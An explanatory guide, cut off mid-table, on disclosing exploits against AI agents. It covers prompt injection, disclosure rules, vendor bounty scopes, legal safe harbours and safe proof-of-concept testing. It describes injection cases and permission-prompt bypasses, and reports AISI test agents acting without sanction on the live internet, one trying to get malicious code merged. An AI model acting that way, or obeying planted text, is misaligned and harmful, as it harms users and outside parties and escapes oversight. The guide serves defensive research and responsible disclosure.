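# Disclosing exploits against deployed AI agents, and how much can be left to user caution

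## AI agents, prompt injection and the rules of vulnerability disclosure

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read files, browse the web, send messages or run commands for a user. Software companies sell agents as coding assistants, as browser agents that click and type on web pages, and as copilots inside office programs. Security researchers regularly find exploits against these products, which are working ways to use a flaw to cause something neither the user nor the vendor intended, such as leaking private files or running an attacker's code. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting such findings to people who can act on them. The software industry took some thirty years to settle its disclosure rules, most of them before anyone sold an agent. A researcher who holds an exploit has to decide whom to tell, when to publish and how much to show. The vendor can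 fix the product or only warn its users, and a warning raises the question of how much of the risk users can reasonably be left to manage.

### A coding assistant at work

Suppose a developer downloads a software project from a public website and asks a coding assistant to review it. The assistant's language model only produces text, so it cannot open files itself. The harness is ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions and holds the permissions. It sends the model the developer's request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to read a file, such as the installation notes. The harness reads the file and adds its contents to everything the model has received so far. The model then continues, perhaps by outputting a request to run the project's tests. This cycle repeats, often dozens of times, until the review is finished.

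Permissions determine which of these requests the harness carries out. Many harnesses show the developer a permission prompt, a request to approve one action before the agent takes it. Others offer an auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether each action may run. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about the subject, noted that Anthropic made auto mode the default for most plans of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 14 August 2026. The developer may also confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, credentials and networks it can reach. Without a sandbox, a coding assistant typically has the same access to the machine as the developer.

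Now suppose that a stranger has written a comment into the project's code, addressed to any AI that reads it. The model receives the comment the same way it received the developer's request, and may act on it. This is prompt injection, in which text placed in material the agent reads steers it away from what its user asked. The attacker needs no password or contact with the developer, only a place to leave text that the agent will read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists such places for a browser agent, including emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent came across a hostile email in the user's inbox and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

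### Why no complete fix is in sight

Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects a name or an address, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's entry to the database separately, so that the database cannot treat the entry as a command. SQL injection did a great deal of damage for a decade or more and is now rare.

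On 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, explained why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. Engineers can keep a database's commands separate from its data. A language model receives the developer's request, the vendor's rules and the stranger's comment as a single stream of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Vendors can mark some stretches as data, or train the model to give more weight to others, and both measures help. But the model uses the marks as cues for its prediction and can misjudge them. Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison described in June 2026, supports this. The models they studied gave more weight to the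 style of a passage than to the tags that marked where it came from.

David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they cannot fix this one, and that prompt injection may never be mitigated the way SQL injection was. He advises designers to assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and to use fixed rules outside the model to limit what it can do; where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

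OpenAI came to much the same conclusion two weeks later. On 22 December 2025, it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. It had trained an automated attacker to search for injections, found a new class of them, and retrained its browser agent to resist that class. OpenAI expects to repeat this cycle for years.

Measured resistance has improved a good deal since then. Willison reports an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode. This is a strong result, but if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 is still compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4 per cent, and attackers can use scenarios that were not tested. Later the same month, the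 researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that starts from a website and runs the attacker's code on the user's machine. He claims that it works 80 per cent of the time. One of Willison's readers argued, and Willison agreed, that this was not prompt injection in the classic sense because the model never obeyed hostile instructions. That distinction may matter little to a developer whose machine runs the attacker's code.

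### How software disclosure got its rules

Until the early 1990s, details of security flaws circulated mostly on closed lists of experts. Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993, made them available to everybody, and the practice of publishing a flaw's details immediately became known as full disclosure. Rauch (1999), a founder of the website that ran the list, defended the practice in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* He argued that an honest finder is seldom the first to discover a flaw, that exploits tend to surface anyway while the vendor is still working on a patch, and that administrators who know of the problem can at least protect themselves. His critics replied that overworked administrators could not keep up and that publication armed attackers. Rauch granted that it put dangerous code into some irresponsible hands. Full disclosure was also meant to embarrass vendors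 into acting faster, though Rauch denied that embarrassment was the point.

Even Bugtraq's moderator, Aleph One (1999), recommended in *Administrivia* giving the vendor one or two weeks to respond before posting to the list. In June 2000 a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote down a similar practice as RFPolicy, which the University of Fribourg describes as the first attempt to formalise the practice. According to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, version 2.0 gave vendors five working days to reply to the person who had reported a bug. The rule was meant to make vendors reply, and it left the finder to decide what to eventually publish.

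Vendors preferred a stricter arrangement, which they called responsible disclosure. The finder told only the vendor until a patch was out, and the vendor had no deadline. SecurityFocus (2001) reported that Elias Levy, who had moderated Bugtraq, saw such restrictions as an "information cartel". Microsoft later dropped the word "responsible" as too loaded. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Katie Moussouris, kept the private report but allowed finder and vendor to publish together before a patch exists if attacks are already under way. She opposed full disclosure, arguing that the vast majority of customers will only be protected by an update. Coordinated disclosure now has a broader meaning, which is telling the vendor privately first and publishing after a fix or an announced deadline.

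The disclosure deadline came from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-funded body that passes reports between finders and vendors. In October 2000 it announced on Bugtraq that it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Hernan (2000) wrote in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that the aim was to balance the public's need to know against the vendor's need for time. The deadline also gave researchers less reason to publish on their own. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which still sets 45 days, explains that people often feel forced to do so when they see no prospect of responsible publication. Government Technology reported at the time of the announcement that CERT/CC would still refuse to publish exploits.

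Google's research team Project Zero adopted a disclosure deadline after letting vendors set the timing for more than a decade, during which many fixes took over six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team now gives vendors 90 days, which Google (2015) called a middle-of-the-road choice when it extended the rule to the rest of the company. If the vendor ships a fix in time, the details stay private for another 30 days while users install it. By the end of July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5 per cent of the team's reports under deadline. That figure somewhat overstates how well the rule works, since Project Zero concedes that some vendors put its reports ahead of those that carry no deadline. Since July 2025 the team has also announced within about a week that a report exists, without technical details. A chip maker may have a fix ready long before the phone makers that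 depend on it pass the fix on, and an early notice lets them prepare (Willis, 2025).

Two international standards cover the vendor's side of disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 (2018) gives vendors guidelines on receiving reports and publishing information about remedies, and ISO/IEC 30111 (2019) covers the investigation and repair in between. ISO/IEC 29147 is for vendors who choose to practise disclosure, so it isn't binding by itself. In July 2026, government cyber security bodies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK also issued joint guidance. According to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*, it covers the handling of a report from arrival through legal authorisation to remediation.

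A vendor may run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. Its policy defines a scope (the products and kinds of flaw it accepts) and sometimes includes a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The researcher usually supplies a proof of concept, a harmless demonstration that the exploit works. If the vendor accepts the report, it may publish an advisory that names the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. The flaw may also receive a CVE, a public identifier that scanners and security teams use to track it.

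### Where agents strain the rules

An early report of prompt injection came on 3 May 2022, when Jon Cefalu of Preamble, a small AI safety company, emailed OpenAI about a flaw in GPT-3, the language model on which many developers were then building products. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggested ways to reduce the risk on 19 May. The timeline lists no further events until 22 September, when Preamble made the report public, 142 days after the first email.

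The attack was already public by then. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits the public release to Riley Goodside, who demonstrated the attack on Twitter in September. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Preamble had described the issue in an academic paper a few days before Twitter users hijacked a GPT-3 bot that advertised remote jobs. Hundreds of people joined in, and the bot shut down. In a comment under Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), Cefalu said he published because of the news coverage and the use of the attack in the wild.

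CERT/CC's rule would have made the report public on 17 June and Project Zero's on 1 August, both well before the week the bot was attacked. Neither deadline would have produced a patch, because none was available. Earlier publication could have warned people building on GPT-3 to keep strangers' text away from it or to give it less to do. That would have been a real benefit, though the deadlines were meant to produce patches.

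The first difficulty is deciding who should receive the report. Project Zero sends its reports to whoever develops the fix, which presumes that somebody does. In the coding assistant, one company may have trained the model, a second written the harness and a third supplied a tool, while a fourth hosts the hostile comment. The harness maker cannot retrain the model, and the model maker does not control the permissions that the harness grants. Willis describes a similar problem for phone makers and chip makers, but there the faulty code can at least be located.

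Disclosure rules also assume that the vendor can reproduce the bug. An ordinary software flaw will usually recur given the same input under the same conditions. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a hostile comment may succeed in one run and fail in the next. If an attack works one time in ten, an engineer who tries it five times has a 59 per cent chance of never seeing it work, and may close the report in good faith.

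A patch can still fix a flaw that lies in the harness. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had got Anthropic's Claude chat to leak a user's name, home city and employer by visiting a web page and following a trail of links. Anthropic closed the route by removing Claude's ability to follow links inside pages it had fetched. Håkon Måløy found a deeper flaw in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Hidden text in a source document could make Copilot alter the document a user was drafting and copy the hidden text into it, so that the new document spread the attack further. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before publication, and Willison found no mitigation that covered the whole class of attack. A 90-day disclosure deadline is meant to give a vendor time to release a fix, but a fix of that kind may never come for attacks like this.

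CVE entries rely heavily on version numbers, which users can check to find out whether they are safe. A coding assistant's harness may well have a version number, but the model behind it often runs on the vendor's servers. *FLARE-AI* (2026) points out that, with hosted software in general, users cannot see which version they are using and outsiders may be unable to reproduce an issue once the vendor has dealt with it. When OpenAI retrained its browser agent in December 2025, it sent the new model to all users of the browser. Users did not have to wait for an update, but outsiders had little means of checking what had changed or whether a later model had brought the weakness back.

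All of these rules also assume that finder and vendor broadly agree on what a vulnerability is. Project Zero says that it rarely disagrees with developers even about severity. For most software, this agreement rests on security boundaries, which are protections the vendor commits to maintaining, so a way through one counts as a vulnerability. David C points out that current models enforce no such boundary between instructions and data. A vendor can therefore reply, without obvious bad faith, that an agent that followed a stranger's text was working as designed. Whether this calls for new rules is in dispute. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) for a separate process suited to machine learning, whereas Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* presents the FLARE-AI project as a way to fit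 AI flaws into the existing process. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) treats the question as open. For now, each vendor answers it in its own disclosure policy, usually in the paragraphs on scope.

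## Finding out what a vendor accepts and what protects the researcher

A researcher who thinks a hostile web page can hijack an agent should read the vendor's disclosure policy before testing further. The policy gives the scope, the address for reports and the limits on testing. A safe harbour usually covers only research that followed these rules, so a researcher who tests before reading them may break one and lose that protection.

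### Finding the reporting channel

More than a third of AI vendors publish no way to report a flaw, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh. They took 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each company's policy on reporting flaws in the files where websites give a security contact, on bug bounty platforms, and through web searches. They found 168 policy documents. For the other 96 companies (36 per cent), they found nothing, not even an email address. They concede that they may have missed some channels, but a researcher with a flaw to report would probably miss them too.

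About 40 per cent of the companies ran a bug bounty, though ten of them showed its scope only to invited researchers. Another 16 per cent published rules for reports without offering payment, and 21 companies gave little more than a contact address. Whether a company had a reporting channel depended heavily on the kind of product. Only 8 per cent of model suppliers lacked one, against 68 per cent of companies selling platforms for data science and machine learning.

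Researchers can't always tell from a product's name who handles its flaws. GitHub's own bounty covers parts of its coding assistant, Copilot. Its owner, Microsoft, maintains the Copilot chat extension and inline suggestions in the editor Visual Studio Code, and GitHub directs reports about those features to Microsoft. Agents that run on another company's model raise the same problem. Piao, Li and Woods recommend that the makers of such products either forward reports to the model's supplier or disclose which AI services they depend on.

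A vendor's reporting channel and rules can also change. On 7 May 2026, Anthropic closed its older disclosure programme to new reports and sent researchers to its bug bounty on HackerOne (Anthropic, 2026). The older rules excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", a phrase that does not appear in the bounty's list of exclusions. A researcher working from a saved copy of the old rules might drop a finding that Anthropic would now consider.

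Some researchers can sell a report to someone other than the vendor, which helps when the vendor pays nothing. 0DIN, a bounty program run by Mozilla, pays for flaws in other companies' AI products, including Cursor, Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas browser and Google's coding tool Antigravity. It offers $5,000 to $15,000 for an exploit that runs commands through the product and $2,500 to $7,500 for one that alters data without permission. But Mozilla cannot give anyone permission to test on another company's servers.

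### Reading the scope

Only 48 of the 264 companies (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao, Li and Woods divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement.

Of the 14 policies that named prompt injection, ten accepted reports of it. Of the 11 that named jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its own safety rules, only three accepted reports of it. One reason for the difference is that prompt injection lets a stranger harm the user, while a jailbreak, as Google explained when it declined such reports, affects only the user's own session. The samples are small, and a single vendor changing its policy on prompt injection would move the acceptance rate from 71 per cent to 64 or 79.

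Vendors accepted flaws more readily when their policies described the effect rather than the technique. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised data access accepted it, as did every policy that mentioned permission bypass. If a hostile email makes an office copilot forward private files, one vendor may file the report under data access and another under prompt injection, so a researcher has good reason to describe the effect first in a report.

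The study also counted the reasons that vendors gave for excluding AI flaws:

- Eight vendors wanted a more demonstrable impact. Asana, for example, excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact".
- Seven regarded the behaviour as expected of a language model.
- Five, including Meta, objected that the flaw would not recur consistently.
- Four considered the risk low enough to accept.
- Two, including OpenAI, objected that they could not fix the flaw directly.

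A researcher can answer objections about impact and reproducibility with better evidence, but evidence will not help much when a vendor considers the behaviour expected or impossible to fix. A researcher who finds either of those reasons in a vendor's policy can expect a dispute.

Piao, Li and Woods sorted all 264 companies into three profiles. The 46 proactive companies made clear how they handle AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, gave explanations or testing guides. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, mostly just listed products or types of flaw, and eight took AI reports through a separate, unpaid channel. The 115 silent companies, the largest group, had a reporting channel but no rules for AI. The remaining 103 were classed as restrictive, but only seven of them refused AI reports outright. The other 96 had no reporting channel.

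Vendors change the scope of these policies more often than any other part. The study traced 205 AI-related changes by 46 vendors between 2018 and 2025, and more than 57 per cent concerned which products and flaws were eligible. Some of the early dates may be unreliable. For example, the study lists Asana as accepting prompt injection in 2020, two years before Preamble's report to OpenAI and before the attack had a widely used name.

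A study of policy texts cannot show how vendors respond to reports. Cursor's policy does not mention AI, yet the company has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. By contrast, Willison (2025) noted in November 2025 that Google's rules page for Antigravity listed data theft and code execution by prompt injection through its browser agent as known issues. Google said it was working on them, but it did not reward reports of them. Readers also cannot learn from the texts how many reports each vendor accepts, how quickly it replies or whether it pays what researchers think a flaw is worth.

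### What four vendors accept

OpenAI has changed its position since Piao, Li and Woods placed it among the companies with an unpaid side channel and quoted its argument that model flaws suit bug bounties poorly because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty to the public. According to heise online's *OpenAI supplements bug bounty program with data security*, researchers could previously take part only by invitation. The programme accepts prompt injection when, at least half the time, an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. Jailbreaks remain outside the programme, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks.

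The 50 per cent rule saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that would be very useful to an attacker. If an email hijacks an agent in one run out of ten, an attacker who sends it to a thousand people whose agents read their mail can expect about a hundred successes. OpenAI may still want to hear about such an attack, since it considers some other flaws case by case, but a researcher cannot count on a reward.

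Google's AI bounty program pays for prompt injections that cause harm such as a data leak, but not for those that only change what the model writes. When the program launched in October 2025, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope. The same article lists attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information without the user's approval, as in scope. Google's own examples of such attacks include prompt injections. According to OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, one makes Google Home unlock a door, and another summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

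The highest base reward in Google's AI bug bounty, $20,000, is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in flagship products such as Search and the Gemini apps. The same attacks on standard products, including the coding agent Jules, earn $15,000. Bonuses can raise the top payment to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

Anthropic's bounty rules, as of the 7 May 2026 version, do not mention prompt injection. The bounty covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, and excludes "issues related to model content and responses", such as jailbreaks. An injection that gets past a permission check in Claude Code's harness looks like a flaw in code. An injection that only gets the model to misuse a tool the user has already approved is harder to classify, and the rules leave that decision to Anthropic. Jailbreaks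 go to a separate address, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* seeks universal ones, which reliably get forbidden answers from a model whatever the question.

Two notes in Anthropic's rules apply directly to agents. The first covers exploits that bypass the permission prompt Claude Code shows before it runs a command. Anthropic was working on a general fix for these. It still welcomed reports of them but warned that it would probably close many as duplicates. The second covers a setting that lets Claude Code edit files without asking. Other software on the machine may then run the edited files, and Anthropic holds the user who turned on the setting responsible for that. A researcher who demonstrates this effect therefore can't claim a bounty, however serious the result.

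GitHub's position is close to Google's. It knows that text in code comments, issue descriptions and repository files can steer Copilot, and it does not reward reports that show only that. An injection may qualify for a reward if it has a concrete security impact, such as exposing data from another customer or repository.

Microsoft's own programme was among the nine that gave researchers the most guidance in the Edinburgh study. It grades AI flaws on a separate severity scale. Microsoft changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor, mostly to adjust how it grades and pays for reports. The table below therefore gives GitHub's rules, which apply only to GitHub's programme and not to Microsoft's Copilot features.

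| Vendor and date of rules | Is prompt injection against agents in scope? | What the report must show | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Not named. Flaws in code and infrastructure are in scope, model responses are not | A working proof of concept, with steps detailed enough for Anthropic to reproduce it | No maximum in the policy text |
| GitHub, undated | Only with a concrete security impact | An effect such as exposure of another customer's data or a bypass of authorisation | $500 in one reported case |
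| Google, October 2025 | Yes, if it changes a victim's account or data, or leaks information | The harmful effect itself. An older Google programme for abuse risks also scored an attack's probability | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Yes | A harmful action or a leak of sensitive data, in at least half of attempts | No sum in the announcement |

Payments can be far below the advertised maximum. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that researchers received $100 from Anthropic and $500 from GitHub for reports on agents. Under Anthropic's rules, $100 is also the discretionary reward for a report that leads only to a documentation change, so a vendor can pay little for a report if it responds to the flaw with a warning.

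Vendors are also setting stricter requirements for all reports, because AI tools now produce so many of them. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023 and an average report three times as long. Anthropic requires researchers to validate every flaw and may close theoretical reports from scanners or AI tools as "Not Applicable". In October, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google had stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty programme, because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers. Anyone who finds a flaw in Google's open-source agent code should check which programme, if any, now accepts it.

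These rules can change at short notice. Anthropic reserves the right to amend its policy at any time, but it judges each report by the version in force when the researcher disclosed the flaw. Keeping a dated copy of the policy may settle a later argument about scope.

### Checking the testing rules

The testing rules limit what a researcher may do to prove a flaw. In the Edinburgh study, 73 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI had rules on how to conduct tests, against 39 per cent of the others. Some of these rules are hard to apply. One vendor forbade "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which could cover almost any injection that works.

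Anthropic's rules are more precise. A researcher may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. The researcher may not endanger other people's accounts, disrupt the service for customers, or download or keep data. Anyone who reaches someone else's data by accident must say so in the report.

For an agent, this means the researcher should use one of their own accounts to hold the hostile document and another to play the victim, and put invented data in the files at risk. This takes more work than testing on a real inbox, but a real inbox contains messages from other people who haven't agreed to the test.

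Planting the hostile text somewhere public is riskier. A comment in a public code repository can reach any agent that reads the page, including strangers' agents. Even a harmless effect, such as creating an empty file, would then occur on machines the researcher has no permission to touch. A private repository, or a web page that only the test agent will visit, avoids the problem. If an exploit depends on a public place, for example because the agent treats text from a well-known site differently, the researcher can ask the vendor to arrange a test.

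### What a safe harbour covers

In the United States, the main computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorised access to a computer and also lets companies sue. Copyright law forbids breaking the technical locks that protect software. A vendor can also enforce its terms of service, often by closing the researcher's account.

A safe harbour covers only the vendor's own legal claims. Piao, Li and Woods found one in 67 per cent of the 48 policies that mentioned AI and in 18 per cent of the 120 that did not. That comes to about 54 safe harbours, or about one for every five of the 264 companies. Companies that mention AI also tend to have fuller policies in other respects, so the higher rate does not show that attention to AI leads vendors to protect researchers. Most of the policies that required researchers to obey the law did not specify which laws.

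Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy if the researcher acted in good faith, which Anthropic alone decides. The researcher must also have complied with every applicable law. This weakens the promise, because researchers most need protection when it is unclear whether a test was lawful. Researchers may not make threats or demand payment when they report, and people living in countries under US sanctions do not qualify.

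The promise also depends on when the researcher publishes. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to reveal nothing until it gives written permission. The policy sets no limit on how long this can take, though it refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. A researcher who published after 90 days, as Project Zero does, could lose the safe harbour if Anthropic had not yet agreed. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes a milder consequence under the slogan "we buy bugs, not silence". Google pays only researchers who give it time to repair the flaw, but does not try to control what they publish.

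A vendor's statement that it authorises the testing is stronger than a promise not to sue, because authorisation bears on whether there was an offence at all and so can help if a prosecutor gets involved. HackerOne offers vendors a standard text of this kind, called the Gold Standard Safe Harbor. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's closed programme marks it as covered, but as of 7 May 2026 the same field is empty in the record of the bounty that replaced it. That may only mean that nobody filled it in. Anthropic's policy invites researchers to write with questions, so it is sensible to ask whether the bounty is covered before starting a long project.

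HackerOne has since added a separate safe harbour for AI research, because some AI testing does not look much like security research. Checking whether a model gives biased or dangerous answers, for example, may not involve breaking into anything. Vendors that adopt the safe harbour agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised. The field for it in Anthropic's record is also empty.

### The law beyond the vendor

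In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make products or their users safer. The department added that claiming to do research does not protect someone who looks for flaws in a system to extort its owner.

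This was an improvement for researchers, but it has limits. The policy guides federal prosecutors, and defendants have no right to rely on it in court. It does not bind state prosecutors, foreign authorities or companies that bring their own lawsuits, and the department can change it without asking Congress. It also fits some AI research better than the rest, since using hidden text to make an agent leak files exposes a security flaw in the ordinary sense, while testing for biased answers probably does not.

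Every three years the Librarian of Congress decides on exemptions from copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks. In October 2024 the Librarian declined a proposed exemption for researchers who test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office had advised against it because most of the obstacles that researchers described, such as closed accounts and restrictive terms of service, did not come from the ban, so an exemption could not have removed them.

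An older exemption for good-faith security research remained, covering software on devices the researcher has lawfully acquired and tests on other computers with their owner's permission. Testing a coding assistant's harness on the researcher's own laptop is therefore more likely to be covered than testing the model on the vendor's servers. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and co-authors, proposed that AI companies make two commitments to researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules of disclosure. The legal commitment is a promise not to sue them, and the technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts for the testing, with a fair way to appeal. The technical commitment matters because testing often looks like abuse. An automated filter that detects hostile instructions to an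 agent has little means of telling a researcher from an attacker, and a closed account can end a project even without a lawsuit.

Companies have done more to protect researchers from legal action than from account suspension. Two thirds of the policies that mention AI now include a safe harbour, and OpenAI's bounty gives agent testers a new recognised channel. But Anthropic's safe harbour covers legal action and includes no commitment about accounts. Google comes a little closer to protecting accounts, because its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. That exception is useful on appeal, though it may not stop an automatic suspension.

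### Other people's data and other companies' services

The largest remaining legal risk arises when a test goes beyond the vendor's systems. This happens easily with agents, which are built to connect one service to another. For example, a researcher might test whether a coding assistant obeys hostile text in an issue on a code-hosting site and then sends a file to an outside server. That test touches several companies' systems, but a safe harbour from the assistant's maker binds only that maker.

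OpenAI accepts reports about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools and data, but requires testers to obey the terms of service of any third party involved. Anthropic's older policy excluded systems belonging to other companies, even when they ran under an Anthropic web address. Under that policy, researchers had to follow those companies' disclosure rules and send each company a separate report when one flaw affected several. If a third party has no disclosure policy, the researcher has to go by its ordinary terms of service, which often prohibit all testing.

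A vendor cannot waive other people's rights over their data. If an exploit exposes a stranger's messages, privacy law may still apply to a researcher who saves them. A careful researcher stops as soon as real data appears, keeps none of it and tells the vendor what was visible. Screenshots taken to prove the flaw need the same care, since they may contain the exposed data.

If an exploit needs an outside service, the researcher can often run a substitute, such as a private server in place of the attacker's or a self-hosted copy of an open-source tool in place of the public one. This proves less than a test against the real service, which may have its own defences, so the disclosure report should state which parts the researcher tested and which they only inferred.

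## Proving an exploit and writing the report

Most vendors that accept reports about their agents expect a working proof of concept. The researcher has to produce one without exposing anyone to the exploit. This is harder with an agent than with ordinary software, because an agent chooses its own actions and may act differently on the next run.

### Testing without harming anyone

Test accounts and a private repository keep other people out of the experiment. To prove a leak, the researcher also needs something harmless to steal, such as a dummy secret, a made-up string that looks like an access key but opens nothing. It should sit in a folder with no real files and be different for each run. If the string then turns up in the log of a server the researcher controls, it identifies the run that leaked it. To prove that an attacker could run code, the code only needs to create an empty file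 and stop.

Once the string has arrived or the file exists, the researcher has proved the effect and should not test what else the exploit could reach. The researcher can repeat the same harmless test to measure how often it works, since every run stays inside their own accounts.

An agent can also do harm that the researcher did not plan. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing acted against real people and organisations. Willison recounts that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber attacks. AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned activity on the live internet across 122 test runs. In the most serious, an agent tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

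A researcher can avoid this by running the agent in a sandbox that can reach only the model and the researcher's own server. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did something similar when it tested whether hostile text could make an agent download and run an untrusted program. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the agent worked in an isolated container that stood in for the user's computer.

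### A public challenge with consent

Some owners invite strangers to attack their agents. In February 2026, Irarrázaval (2026) described in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* how he gave an email address to his assistant, which ran on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI agents. The assistant could read a file of secrets, and he challenged readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, to extract its contents by email. The assistant used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and about fifteen lines of instructions told it never to reveal the file or run commands in response to anything in an email.

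Willison (2026) reported that by June about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts and nobody had obtained the secret. The test harmed no one because Irarrázaval owned the assistant and the secret, and the participants knew what they were taking part in. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) describes a contest that also gave people a safe place to practise such attacks. But Irarrázaval's consent did not cover Google, which carried his mail. The flood of messages set off Google's fraud detection, and he lost access to his account for three days.

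The result is good evidence that a capable model can resist many casual attacks. It is weaker evidence that the fifteen lines helped. Irarrázaval concluded that simple instructions work, but he did not run the assistant without them, and he also thought the choice of model was probably why nobody succeeded.

The assistant was also unusually alert. After a few hundred attacks it began to skip emails that looked like injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. At around the 500th email it recorded in its memory that it was probably the subject of a coordinated security exercise. An agent that received one hostile email among a week's invoices would have no such warning. Ignoring every email would also have kept the secret safe, and the reported results don't show how well the assistant handled ordinary mail.

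Most participants tried a single message, or variations on one, rather than a long exchange. Irarrázaval thought a patient attacker who wrote back and forth twenty times would be more dangerous. More effort can make attacks more successful. In CAISI's tests on a version of Claude from October 2024, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, while attacks that CAISI and AISI developed for that model succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks not used to develop them.

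CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a larger contest with a different outcome, in which more than 400 people attacked 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. They made over 250,000 attempts, an average of about 19,000 per model. That is three times as many as the email challenge received, and the attempts covered many scenarios rather than one inbox. Willison still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

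### Locating the fault

If an exploit works, the researcher needs to know why. The model may have followed hostile text, the harness may have allowed an action it should have blocked, or the configuration may have given the agent more access than its task required. Many exploits need all three failures, but vendors treat each kind differently.

Before blaming hostile text for an agent's behavior, the researcher should run the same task without that text. *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of attacks that make agents leak data, paired every poisoned web page with a clean one. A trial counted as a successful attack only if the agent behaved safely on the clean page and leaked data on the poisoned one. Without this control, a researcher may mistake an agent's ordinary error for the effect of an attack.

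The researcher can usually determine from the harness's log of requests and actions whether the model requested the harmful action, whether the harness should have stopped it, and whether the effect persists under the default settings.

| Where the fault lies | What points to it | Usual remedy | Likely view of the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model requests the harmful action only when the hostile text is present | Retraining, which lowers the success rate | A known weakness, unless the effect is serious |
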